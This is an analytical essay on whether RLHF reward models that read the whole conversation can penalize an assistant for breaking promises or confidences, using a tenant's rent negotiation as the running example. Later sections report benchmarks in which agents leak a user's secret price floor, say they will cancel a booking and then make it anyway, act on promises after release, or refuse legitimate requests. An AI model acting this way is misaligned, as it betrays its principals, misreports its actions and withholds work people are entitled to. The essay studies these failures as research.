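# Whether reading the full conversation transcript makes response-level reward models history-sensitive

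## How reward models score a reply in a conversation, and what the dispute is about

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of what the models write. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to state as rules, such as tact or usefulness. People compare outputs, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. Paul Christiano and colleagues introduced the core idea in 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT applied it to large language models in 2022. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces the method's roots to economics, philosophy and optimal control.

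When people compare chatbot outputs, they usually compare single replies. Some values, though, concern how a reply relates to what came before it, such as keeping a promise or staying loyal to someone who has shared a confidence. Critics say that judgements of single replies cannot teach such values. One answer is that the reward model, which scores replies, receives the whole conversation along with the reply, so it can give a betrayal a low score at the turn where it happens.

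For example, a tenant is using an AI assistant to negotiate her rent. Early on, she says she can pay at most 1,500 a month and asks the assistant not to tell the landlord, and it promises not to. After several turns about the boiler and the length of the lease, she asks for a friendly message to the landlord about renewing. Reply A is warm, clear and specific, but it mentions her 1,500 limit. Reply B is duller. It says she would like to stay and asks what rent the landlord has in mind. If she sends A without reading it carefully, the landlord will learn her limit. A is the better message when judged on its own, and only the earlier turns show that it breaks the assistant's promise.

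The history, written h, is everything before the reply, including the user's last request. The reply is written a, and the history and reply together make up the transcript.

### From a choice between two replies to a reward

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected human preferences between replies in dialogue. Anthropic hired crowdworkers to hold open-ended conversations with a model. At each model turn, the interface displayed two replies, the worker picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation yielded about four such choices. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke harmful output and picked the more harmful reply, so those conversations tended to become more harmful as they went on.

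Each choice is a response-level comparison, in which a worker reads one history and two replies and picks the better reply. Workers could also say how strongly they felt, but Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight. The data would therefore not distinguish a worker appalled by the leaked rent ceiling from one who mildly preferred reply B.

Lambert notes in *Preference Data* that developers normally collect a verdict only on the last prompt of a conversation, not at every turn. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did the same at NVIDIA for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a public dataset of 40,476 comparisons. Three to five raters per item saw a conversation, 3.5 turns long on average and capped at 2,000 words, and compared two versions of the final assistant turn. The users' messages came from logs of real chats, but Wang and colleagues had language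 models write new assistant turns in between. If the original assistant had made a promise, the raters' version might lack it, even though the user's later messages still relied on it.

The next step fits the reward model to these verdicts. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a rule for turning scores into probabilities of winning a comparison. With r(h, a) for the score of reply a after history h, it reads:

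P(A preferred to B, given h) = σ( r(h, A) − r(h, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. If reply A scores one point higher than reply B, the predicted probability that a rater picks A is about 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to about 88%.

Training on many pairs of replies adjusts the reward model so that it gives higher probability to the raters' choices. For each pair, it minimises the loss −log σ( r(h, chosen) − r(h, rejected) ). If the rater picked the discreet reply B but the reward model scores A one point higher, the loss is about 1.31. If training changes the scores so that B leads by one point, the loss falls to about 0.31.

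The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score does not change the predicted choices. So if a message to a landlord scores 3 and a cake recipe scores 1, the scores do not show which is better.

The last step trains the language model itself, called the policy at this stage. Bai and colleagues used about 137,000 conversation histories from the comparison data as prompts and added 369,000 prompts that a language model had generated. The policy wrote one reply to each prompt, and its reward was the reward model's score for that reply, minus a small penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty's weight was 0.001, and Bai and colleagues suspected that it was unnecessary. This is single-turn training. If the tenant's conversation had been in the data, it would have entered as fixed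 text, including the promise. The policy would have written only the message to the landlord and been rewarded for that message alone.

### What text the reward model receives

The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer on top. In the standard implementation that Lambert gives, the input is the prompt and the reply together, as one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The extra layer converts the model's internal state at the last token into a single number. *Lecture 2*, on the website of Lambert's book, shows a conversation in this form, with the entire history in one sequence and a marker at the start of each system, user or assistant turn.

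In the tenant example, the reward model processes two texts, one ending with reply A and the other with reply B. Both begin with the same conversation, which includes her ceiling, her request for secrecy, the assistant's promise, the talk about the boiler and the lease, and her request for a friendly message. The promise is therefore part of the input when the model scores either reply.

NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward*, released in 2024, takes a multi-turn conversation of up to 4,096 tokens and rates the final assistant turn. *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward-Principle*, from September 2025, has the same token limit and also rates the final turn, but judges it against a written principle. Some newer systems compare replies instead of giving an absolute score. The reward model used to train *Step-Audio-R1.5*, an audio model, compares the policy's reply with a reference reply and grades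 the difference on several levels. According to the *Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026), it compares the two replies under the same multi-turn history.

The length limit restricts how much of a conversation the reward model can read. A sequence of 4,096 tokens is roughly 3,000 English words, which is plenty for the tenant's chat but not enough for a long working session. Bai and colleagues used 1,024 tokens for their earlier reward models and 2,048 for a later one. The input doesn't include a promise that falls outside the window, or anything said in another session or done after the chat ended.

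### The objection, and the reply to it

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) make the objection most directly in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, a paper on companion chatbots. They argue that preference training evaluates the wrong thing. Their table comparing approaches lists the "preference pair" as the unit of ethics and the "single output" as the temporal scope for both RLHF and a variant that trains on the pairs directly, without a reward model. It lists cumulative relational harm as the blind spot. Their own framework, Relate, takes the relationship as its unit and a sustained trajectory as its scope.

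The argument behind the table is that a companion app builds attachment over weeks and months, through persistent memory, emotional mirroring and a consistent persona. On this view, dependency, and grief when the service changes, are properties of the whole course of the relationship, and "no preference pair captures this." The argument also holds that a relational obligation is not a preference, because a preference is what a user would choose if asked, while an obligation can arise from a system's design without anybody choosing it.

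Pasandi and Pasandi's main case is the companion app Replika, whose maker removed romantic and sexual features without notice in February 2023. Posts about mental health on the app's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The harm was serious, but it came from a company's decision about its product, and no method of scoring replies would have caught it, even one that considered a long history. Pasandi and Pasandi argue from concepts and cases, and do not test what a reward model does with a conversation.

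Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a different gap in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. They call existing alignment methods "shallow in time" because people rate answers during the chat or just after it, before they have acted on them. To see what changes later, they built a browser extension that asked for a rating after a conversation and again when a related email arrived, 44 hours later on average. Eight people used it for two weeks, and 71 of their 182 recorded conversations received both ratings. Of the trust ratings that changed, 32 went down and 8 went up. One participant had confidently passed on a chatbot's account of a workplace policy, then learned from a colleague that the policy was no longer in force.

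The study is very small, and trust was the only one of five dimensions where the shift was significant at the usual threshold (p = .045). The point holds without the statistics, though, because people can't rate consequences that only emerge later. Gebreegziabher and colleagues also distinguish their concern from training over many conversational turns, since they are interested in what happens after the conversation ends.

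*Constructive Alignment* (2026) comes closest to using the language of promises. It argues that if preferences change over time, aligning a system to a snapshot of them may misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments.

None of these works discusses an assistant that makes a promise and breaks it six turns later, but they extend naturally to that case. If two replies are compared and each is judged on its own, the comparison doesn't seem to account for loyalty, because reply A alone is a pleasant message containing a number, with nothing disloyal in it.

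The defender points out that the score is r(h, a), which depends on the history h as well as the reply a. The history contains every earlier turn that fits in the window, so the same message can score high after one history and low after another. Preference training would then need no special machinery for promises. The reward model would only need to score reply A, which gives the secret away, below reply B when the history contains the promise, and the penalty would fall on the turn where the assistant breaks it.

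This argument is right as far as it goes. Pasandi and Pasandi partly concede it when they describe raters as judging two responses "in a given context". The phrase "single output" accurately describes what is scored, but it is misleading about what the score can take into account. The argument is a weaker answer to their main worry, because a slow build-up of dependency may contain no turn at which anything goes wrong, and months of companionship do not fit into 4,096 tokens. It also does not help with the repealed policy, since the decisive fact was not in any transcript. At most, it might cover breaches that happen at a particular turn for reasons already in the text.

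### Four questions inside "history-sensitive"

Even in those cases, the defender has shown only that the reward model has access to the promise, not that the promise affects its score. The term "history-sensitive" tends to blur this difference. A score or preference is history-sensitive if it changes for the same reply when a relevant earlier turn is different.

The tenant's case can serve as a history edit test, which checks whether a judge's ranking of two replies flips when the history is edited. The tester rewrites the early exchange so that the tenant says the landlord may as well know her ceiling and the assistant notes it, but leaves everything else unchanged, including the replies. Reply A is now better because it is clearer, gives the landlord something to work with, and betrays nobody. A history-sensitive judge should prefer B after the original history and A after the edited one.

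As a matter of mathematics and architecture, the function can depend on the history, because a score of the form r(h, a) can rank reply B above reply A after one history and A above B after another. A later proof shows that scores given turn by turn can also express any score for a whole conversation.

The reward model learns from raters' choices, so it matters whether those choices depend on the conversation history. A rater who skims the early turns, or forgets the promise by the time the two messages appear, will pick A after both histories. The reward model then learns that A is better. Having the promise in its input doesn't help, because the raters' choices don't vary with it. How carefully raters read is an empirical question.

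Careful labels do not guarantee that the trained reward model depends on the conversation history. The model could come to prefer B by learning that messages to third parties should not mention money. It would then get the tenant's original case right and the edited one wrong. One correct ranking is therefore weak evidence that a reward model uses the history, which is why cases are tested in pairs.

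A history-sensitive reward model may not produce a history-sensitive policy. The policy, which is the language model people talk to, doesn't consult the reward model during a conversation and relies only on what it learned from the scores in training. Even if the reward model passed the edit test every time, the policy might keep secrets only when a request for secrecy resembles those in its training data, or it might withhold the ceiling even from a landlord the tenant wants to tell.

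## What a reward can express when its input is the whole transcript

The defender can claim that the score of one reply may depend on the history, and also that scores for the individual replies can add up to exactly any score a careful judge might give the complete conversation, for whatever reasons. In principle, then, a judge who cares about loyalty over twenty turns can fully express that concern by scoring one turn at a time.

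This claim is true and has a short proof, but it describes what some function could do, whereas training produces one particular function from a limited set of examples.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Reinforcement learning usually treats the world as a Markov decision process, in which an agent in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state with a certain probability. A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, and non-Markovian if it also depends on what happened before. Gaon and Brafman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and is still waiting. If the robot's state records only what people are requesting at that moment, the same delivery in the same state sometimes earns a reward and sometimes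 doesn't. A robot that ignores this may make coffee all the time, or never, depending on how often people ask and how much effort making it takes.

The tenant's secret raises the same problem as the coffee example. Suppose the state holds only her latest request, for a friendly message about renewing the lease. Revealing her limit would sometimes betray her confidence and sometimes help her, and the state doesn't include the information needed to tell which.

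The standard way to handle a reward that depends on history is to add the relevant history to the state. In *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006) give a two-state example in which the agent earns a reward only the first time it reaches the second state. Adding one bit that records whether the agent has been there before turns the two states into four, only one of which carries a reward, and makes the reward Markovian. The actions and their probabilities stay the same. Thiébaux and colleagues show that any policy for the enlarged process corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original with the same value, so solving the enlarged problem solves the original.

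For a conversation, a few extra bits of state might be enough to record whether the tenant has shared her limit, whether the assistant has promised secrecy, and whether she has since changed her mind. But nobody has to choose these bits in advance, because the whole history always works as a state. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) describes compression as optional. Chat models already work this way, with the text so far as the state h and the next reply as the action a. A score r(h, a) is Markovian in that state even when it depends on a promise from six turns ago.

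*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that no Markovian reward can express certain tasks. The proof assumes a fixed set of states, and the paper leaves out history-based rewards. The result therefore applies to a reward model that reads only the last message, but not to one that reads the whole transcript.

### The same two messages after three histories

The invented scores below illustrate the defender's point. The tenant's final request and the two replies are identical in all three conversations. Only reply A mentions her 1,500 limit. The last column applies the Bradley–Terry rule to the two scores.

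| Earlier in the conversation | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted share of raters choosing B |
|---|---|---|---|
| She asked for secrecy and the assistant promised it | −1.0 | 1.4 | 92% |
| She shared the limit in confidence, and the assistant promised nothing | 0.5 | 1.4 | 71% |
| The assistant promised secrecy, and she later said the landlord may know | 2.0 | 1.4 | 35% |

Reply B is a decent, slightly dull message whatever came before, so its score doesn't change. Reply A gets three different scores for the same words. Betraying a confidence lowers its score, breaking an explicit promise lowers it more, and once she has allowed disclosure, A is the better message. A function with these values passes the history edit test.

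Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, make it possible to say exactly why a reward based on the latest exchange alone must fail here. Let u be the value of a sequence of exchanges, and let t be an earlier exchange placed in front of two possible continuations, A and B. They prove that a reward computed from the latest exchange can represent someone's preferences only if, for some number γ(t) between 0 and 1,

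u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [ u(A) − u(B) ]

If a reward looks only at the last exchange, an earlier exchange can shrink the preference between two continuations but can't reverse it. In the table, B leads by 2.4 after one earlier conversation, and A leads by 0.6 after another. Multiplying a single gap by non-negative numbers can't produce both results. Anyone who cares about promises has preferences that reverse in this way, so the critics would be right about such a reward.

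### Turn scores that add up to any verdict

The table concerns one reply. The claim about whole conversations needs a proof. Let G be any rule that gives a number to a transcript ending in an assistant reply. G may reward kept promises, punish disloyalty or respond to the shape of the conversation in ways that nobody could write down. Let p_t be the transcript up to and including reply t, and set G(p_0) = 0 for the point before the assistant has replied at all. Now give reply t the score

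r(p_t) = G(p_t) − G(p_{t−1})

The longer transcript p_t contains the shorter one, so a scorer that reads p_t has everything it needs to work out both terms. For a conversation with T replies, the scores add up to

[G(p_1) − G(p_0)] + [G(p_2) − G(p_1)] + … + [G(p_T) − G(p_{T−1})] = G(p_T)

Every intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, and G(p_0) is zero, so the sum equals the last value. Rewards computed from the whole transcript can therefore add up to any score of a single conversation. If G is 3.0 just before the tenant's message to the landlord, and the assistant has promised secrecy, reply A lowers it to 2.0 and reply B raises it to 4.4.

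Bowling and colleagues use the same difference to define a reward, and they connect it to preferences through von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms about choice. The axioms require that a person can compare any two options, has no circular preferences, does not let an irrelevant third possibility change a choice, and has a break-even point between better and worse gambles. If someone's preferences over conversations satisfy all four, there is a G whose average value ranks even uncertain outcomes as that person would, and the difference formula splits G into turn scores.

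People might not satisfy the axioms. Bowling and colleagues mention that some philosophers consider virtues such as justice and mercy incomparable, which would violate the first axiom. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, doubts that preferences over whole sequences of events obey the irrelevance axiom, because people often judge what happened by what might have happened instead. A tenant might think worse of an assistant that came close to leaking her limit, even if the landlord never learned it. These are real objections to summing up a conversation in one number, but they apply equally to a rater who scores whole conversations and a reward model that scores replies.

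The proof still holds if the starting value is not zero, since another value only shifts the total by a constant. However, the scores must be added without discounting, or scaled up to compensate for it. Averaging them instead can change the ranking, but only between conversations of different lengths. For example, a total of 4.4 over seven replies averages 0.63, while a total of 4.0 over five replies averages 0.80. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes multi-turn training in which the reward model scores each reply given the conversation up to that reply, which is exactly the form r(p_t), but the policy's reward is the mean of the scores.

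The proof also fixes only the total reward, and how that total is divided among the turns depends on what G gives to unfinished conversations. If G gives them all zero, the last reply receives the entire reward, and a promise broken at reply seven of twelve isn't penalized until reply twelve. Some breaches are hard to attribute to any single turn, whatever G is.

In *Turns Matter*, Dong, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained assistants that watch live video and decide at each moment whether to speak. They scored each unfinished conversation as if the assistant stayed silent from then on. The differences between successive scores add up exactly to the full conversation's score minus the score of one in which the assistant never speaks. When every turn shared the result of the whole conversation, 722 repetitive replies in the training data they analysed earned positive credit because their conversations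 went well overall. When each turn instead received credit only for the part of the score still to come, 432 of those replies got negative credit.

The idea of spreading a final result over earlier steps goes back at least to *RUDDER* (2018), and *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied it to dialogue. Two agents settle a practical matter, such as who will present at a client pitch, and receive a reward only after the last turn, when a program and a language-model judge check the plan they agreed on. After each turn, Kang and colleagues asked the agent what plan it would record if the conversation stopped there, scored the plan's quality, and added the change in score to that turn's reward. The score is zero at the start and at the end, so the additions cancel and each conversation's total reward stays the same.

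The model trained this way succeeded on 28.3% of 240 test tasks, compared with 25.0% for the same learning algorithm with the whole reward at the end and 20.4% before training. The advantage over end-only reward is just eight tasks and could be partly luck. Still, it is consistent with a possibility the proof leaves open, that two reward schemes can give every conversation the same total yet differ in how easily a model learns from them.

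Beyond their complaint about single outputs, Pasandi and Pasandi write that preference optimization "cannot represent relational ethics at all". This is wrong about what scores on replies can express within one transcript. However, their reason is that obligations are not preferences, which concerns where G comes from. If developers derived G from a list of obligations, it would split into turn scores just as well. If they estimate it from raters' choices, the turn scores will miss whatever the raters overlooked.

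### What has to be in the input

A reward model cannot respond to a fact that is missing from its input. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) uses the term "hidden context" for facts that affect people's choices but that the learner never sees, and shows that the learner must average over them. Suppose a reward model sees only the final request and the two replies, and the three histories in the table are equally common. Raters choose B 66% of the time overall, so the model does best by scoring B about 0.67 above the other reply in every case. That is too lenient on the broken promise, and it ranks the replies wrongly for the tenant who has allowed disclosure.

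The same thing happens whenever the deciding fact is outside the transcript. Each scenario in Kang et al. has two versions that differ in one such fact. In the client-pitch scenario, the fact is whether a colleague can attend, which only she knows. Until she mentions it, the same plan fits at most one version. If the tenant tells her assistant in a separate chat that the landlord may know her limit, a reward model that reads only the current conversation will wrongly penalize reply A.

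A length limit can hide part of the transcript from a reward model. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) reports training reward models on inputs cut to at most 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. If the cut removes the oldest text, a long discussion of the boiler could push the promise out, and the model must then give the same scores whether or not the assistant made it. Limits now vary widely. *ToolRM* (2025) allowed 16,384 tokens for the prompt and 4,096 for the response, and *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) allowed 32,768 for each candidate, though screenshots and video use some of that space and leave less for source code. A long limit also doesn't guarantee good judgement. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) reports that reward models performed no better than chance at about 4,000 tokens.

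### What a summary of the past must keep

Long-running systems often replace old text with a summary. In the procedure that *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) formalizes, a compactor shortens the history once it reaches a set fraction of the model's length limit, and later replies depend on the shortened version. If a reward model scores replies against such a summary, the defender's argument holds only if the summary keeps the information the score depends on.

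*Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (2024) gives two conditions for a summary to be as good as the full history. It must contain enough information to evaluate current performance and to update itself as new events occur. The note "do not mention 1,500 to the landlord" meets the first condition when the assistant writes its message. But if the tenant had also said that her sister could decide the matter for her, the note would fail the second, because it isn't enough to determine whether the promise still holds after a later turn reads "my sister says it's fine". A sufficient summary must record what the assistant promised, to whom, and who can cancel the promise.

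A readable summary can easily lose a user's constraints. *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (2026) gives the example of a conversation about a trip to Lisbon, summarized as a moderate-budget four-day visit in early October. The summary is accurate but omits that the traveller wants no rental car and doesn't want a trip built around nightlife.

Some values need a larger summary than others. *Reward Machines* (2020) shows that a fixed, finite list of situations is enough when the reward depends on the past only through a finite set of patterns. The tenant's secret needs four situations: not shared, shared in confidence, promised and released. A finite list can't keep an unlimited count, so a promise to chase the landlord once for every complaint she makes would also need a counter.

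Pitis gives a simple example of an agent that values both work and play and needs memory to follow its best plan. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth only 0.3 but keeps 90% of its value with each day of delay. Working forever is worth 3.00 in total, while the best plan, playing today and then working forever, is worth 3.20. But an agent with no memory faces the same choice tomorrow and again prefers to play first, so it ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00.

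A reward that depends on the past solves this problem. Keeping a full record of states and actions would make the number of possible states grow exponentially with time, but Pitis's method needs only one running number for each objective. After the first day of play, the weight on play falls to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Playing again is then worth 2.68 and starting work is worth 2.70, so the agent starts work. The two weights contain everything about the past that affects this choice. An assistant serving several people with different time horizons would need similar numbers to track its past decisions, even if it never made anyone a promise.

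*A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti et al., 2025) treats the relevant summary of the history as a hidden internal state of the person giving feedback, such as frustration or confidence that grows as they read. A "decoder" maps the history to this state, and the reward depends on the state and the current text and action. Treating the entire history as the state would also work, but learning how the environment behaves would then become exponentially harder as the interaction gets longer. Their method avoids this by learning the decoder separately.

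### Expressible and learned

A reward is expressible if some function of the input computes it, and learned if training finds that function or one close to it. Kausik and colleagues illustrate the gap with a combination lock whose dial clicks only if every digit so far is correct, so the reward for each turn of the dial depends on all the earlier ones. With four digits and ten options each, someone who hears the clicks needs at most 40 tries, while someone who learns only whether the lock opened may need 10,000. The rule is equally expressible in both cases. Kausik and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this exponential growth when feedback comes only at the end. This is an argument for judging replies in a conversation one at a time, provided that the judgements respond to the history.

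The type of example matters too. Gaon and Brafman note that learning even a simple finite machine from an arbitrary set of labelled histories is computationally hard, but becomes manageable if the learner can ask a teacher about histories it chooses. Pairs of conversations that differ in one earlier turn would come closer to such queries than ordinary preference data do. Developers have used the Skywork preference dataset to train several leading reward models. *MUSIC* (2025) describes it as mostly pairs of single-turn conversations, which contain no earlier promise to keep or break, along with longer conversations that differ only in the final turn.

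Models can also overlook information in their input. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024) gave models a written criterion that should have settled the comparison. One criterion stated that the rating should be random and have nothing to do with the response. Added context generally improved the models' predictions, but sometimes they ignored the criterion completely and gave the same answer as without it.

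## Which broken promises and disloyal acts can be penalized at a single turn

In the tenant's case, the turn to penalize is clearly the message that gives away her limit. Other promises are broken without any single message being bad, and some messages that look like betrayals are fine because the person has changed her mind. Whether there is a turn to penalize depends on what the assistant promised and what has happened to the promise since.

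### What a promise consists of

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999), which concerns interacting software agents, defines a commitment as a relation between a debtor who makes it, a creditor who receives it, a condition the debtor must bring about, and a context group whose norms apply. In the tenant's case, the assistant is the debtor and she is the creditor. The condition is that the landlord doesn't learn her limit from the assistant, and the context includes the rules of the company that runs the assistant.

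*Cupid* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) represents a conditional commitment as C(x, y, r, u), meaning that x commits to y that u will hold if r does. For example, a merchant commits to ship an item if the customer pays. Once the customer pays, the commitment becomes unconditional, and the merchant violates it if the item hasn't shipped and never will. If the customer doesn't pay within the time allowed, the commitment expires without a violation.

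A promise can also end early. In Singh's account, the debtor may cancel it within the limits the group's policies set, and the creditor or the context may release the debtor from it. Only a release always clears the debtor. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* treats cancelling before the trigger as ending the commitment, and cancelling afterwards as violating it. So when an assistant announces that it can't keep a promise, a scorer has to check whether the trigger has already occurred.

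Philosophers give the creditor the same power on moral grounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) quotes H. L. A. Hart's view that a promise gives its recipient "a temporary authority or sovereignty" over the promisor's will in that one matter. If the tenant has authority over whether the assistant may mention her limit, she can also allow the assistant to mention it.

The table applies these definitions to six versions of her conversation.

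| Case | What happens | What the scorer must find | Reply to mark down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open breach | The assistant puts her limit in the message to the landlord | The promise, and no later release | That message |
| Omission | The assistant promised to mention the boiler when it next wrote to the landlord, and doesn't | The promise and its trigger | The message without the boiler |
| Proper release | She says the landlord may know, and the assistant mentions the limit | Her release | None |
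| Cancellation by the wrong person | Her flatmate joins the chat and says the landlord may know, and the assistant mentions the limit | Who spoke, and whether she gave him a say | The message with the limit |
| Impossible promise | The assistant promises to write to her on Friday but can't start a conversation | What the assistant is able to do | The reply that makes the promise |
| Gradual disloyalty | Several messages each hint that she is in a weak position | All the messages together | No obvious one |

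### Open breaches

In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) test the kind of breach the defender has in mind, using agents that negotiate for one person with another. In their worked example, a woman selling a used car asks for $15,000, will accept $12,000, and tells her agent not to reveal her minimum or that she is motivated to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price, the agent says she would go as low as $12,000. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500, and the agent accepts it and adds that the seller seems pretty motivated.

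A scorer with the seller's instructions can identify what is wrong with both replies. The first reveals her minimum. The second accepts less than the minimum, gives in to pressure and reveals that she is eager. A search for forbidden numbers would catch only the first, so Li and Shi used a program to check for the withheld facts and two language models to judge everything else.

The seller instructed the agent in one channel, and the agent talked to the buyer in another, so a reward model needs both channels to identify the $12,000 as secret.

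Li and Shi also found that a penalty for leaks must be balanced by one for needless refusals. Of 13 leading models, nine failed in at most 19.5% of test runs and three in at least 53.6%. The three worst models leaked in only 3% of runs, against 12% for the other nine, but failed because they refused legitimate requests, such as one to summarize the user's own notes. A scorer that marked down only leaks would rank those three best. To mark down needless refusals as well, it must work out from the history who is asking and what that person is entitled to know.

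### When the assistant does nothing

An assistant can break a promise to keep quiet only by saying something, but it can break a promise to act by writing a good reply about something else. Shil and Samui (2026), in *SKG-Eval*, an automatic evaluator of dialogue, call one version of this "silent forgetting", in which an earlier constraint or commitment drops out of the conversation without acknowledgement. Their system keeps a running record of the facts and commitments in the dialogue and checks each new reply against it. The search for omissions should start from the promise in this way, because nothing in the reply points back to it.

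Shil and Samui also require that a turn's score depend only on the conversation up to that turn. The turn scores in the proof above meet the same requirement, which isn't a problem when the promise has a clear trigger. If the assistant said it would mention the boiler when it next wrote to the landlord, its next message to the landlord can be penalized for leaving the boiler out.

Suppose instead that the assistant said it would help her compare other flats but didn't say when. After any number of turns, it could still do so in the next one. Chopra and Singh show that a commitment without a deadline may not count as violated at any finite time. They propose writing the deadline into the commitment, such as shipping within five days of payment, and prove that every such commitment is eventually either fulfilled or violated.

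Conversations rarely contain such careful drafting. A scorer could subtract the whole penalty from the last reply's score after the conversation ends, but it can't tell from a transcript that the user won't write again, so the developers would have to supply that fact. The last reply may also be a good answer to an unrelated question.

Omissions are fairly common in language models. Liu and Gabriel (2026), in *PM-Bench*, had agents carry on an activity through a simulated week while deciding whether any postponed task had come due. The best of eight models, tried in eight configurations, scored 65.1% on F1, a measure that counts both missed tasks and false alarms. *TriggerBench* (2026), a set of 1,265 tasks, found that performance dropped notably when the trigger arrived together with a distracting task. An agent can also act too often. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026)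 points out that a one-off intention should stop triggering once the agent has carried it out. A scorer would also need to know when the agent has done so, or it would keep marking down replies for omitting something the assistant had already done.

### Who may cancel a promise

A scorer will mark down a good reply if it finds the promise but misses the release, and will excuse a bad reply if it treats any cancellation as a release. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, tested whether language models can avoid both mistakes when they make promises themselves.

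Wei and colleagues use "standing" to mean the right to release someone from a promise. The creditor has standing, and so does anyone the creditor has named to decide, or anyone the operator's policy authorizes. Rank alone doesn't give someone standing. If an assistant has promised Alice a room, her manager can't cancel the booking merely by being her manager, but a junior colleague can if Alice has put him in charge of it.

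Each test episode is a scripted chat in a company workspace. Someone asks the shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when the agenda is final. The script supplies the assistant's promise in the same words every time. Colleagues then chat and ask small questions, and in most episodes somebody cancels the request. After one or twenty more steps, the chat shows an automatic notice that the condition holds, and the assistant either does the task or doesn't.

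The design crosses fifteen situations with two policies, two delays, eight kinds of task and three wordings, for a total of 1,440 episodes. Wei and colleagues used two kinds of task to tune their prompts and report results on the other 1,080 episodes. The situations differ in who cancels and how. Sometimes a colleague only reports that Alice no longer needs the room, and the assistant should ask her. Sometimes the colleague says that the room is closed. Anyone may point this out, but the assistant should check it. In one situation, Alice cancels and a colleague then says to go ahead after all, which does not undo her cancellation.

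Wei and colleagues distinguish two errors. Override means carrying out a promise after someone with standing has released it. Unauthorized release means dropping a promise because someone without standing said to, without asking the creditor. Both rates are needed to show whether a model follows the rule, because an assistant can avoid every unauthorized release by never dropping a promise, or every override by always dropping it.

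The smaller open models tended to carry out promises even after being released from them. With no policy in the prompt, Qwen3.5-9B carried out 67% of released promises and Gemma-4-12B 53%. When the creditor herself had cancelled, Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69% of runs. In the transcripts, it replies "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday." and then books the room a few turns later.

Two larger models, Qwen3.8-27B and gpt-6.1-sol, had override rates of at most 8%, but they dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs after a colleague cancelled it directly. Adding a paragraph of policy saying who may cancel mostly fixed this, raising their accuracy under the strictest scoring from 35% to 63% and from 50% to 81%. The same paragraph left the smaller models' override rates high and raised the rate for another model, gpt-6-luna, from 21% to 49%. Without the policy, when a colleague revived a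 request that the creditor had cancelled, five of the six models acted on it in 67% to 100% of runs, while gpt-6.1-sol did so in 8%.

### Knowing the rule and knowing whether the promise still binds

To find out what the models lacked, Wei and colleagues added information piece by piece. They first told the models in one sentence that only the person who received a promise, or someone that person names, can release it. In another run they instead showed the model, at every step, a record of the open promise and its creditor. A further run added a line to that record showing whether someone with standing had released the promise. None of these runs included the policy paragraph. Each cell gives the override rate and then the rate of unauthorized release, in percent.

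| Model | No help | The rule | Record of the creditor | Record of the creditor and any release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 / 18 | 72 / 15 | 63 / 19 | 24 / 19 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 / 19 | 46 / 13 | 74 / 3 | 32 / 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 / 61 | 31 / 54 | 47 / 49 | 58 / 43 |
| gpt-6-luna | 21 / 58 | 33 / 55 | 37 / 19 | 3 / 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 / 64 | 6 / 37 | 9 / 10 | 0 / 10 |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 0 / 28 | 3 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

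The rule reduced unauthorized release in the two larger models and did little for override in any. Naming the creditor reduced unauthorized release further but made override worse in three models, because the record went on listing the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. Only the line about the release cut override substantially. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't fit the pattern, but it also dropped 64% of the promises that nobody had cancelled, so much of its behaviour was plain forgetting. (One kind of task inflated that figure by asking models to post an announcement without giving them the text. The main conclusions hold without it.)

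Knowing who may release a promise and knowing whether anyone has done so are therefore separate abilities. Letting the models reason before answering improved only the second. Gemma's override rate fell from 53% to 9%, but without the policy its unauthorized release rate, after subtracting ordinary forgetting, rose from 11% to 46%.

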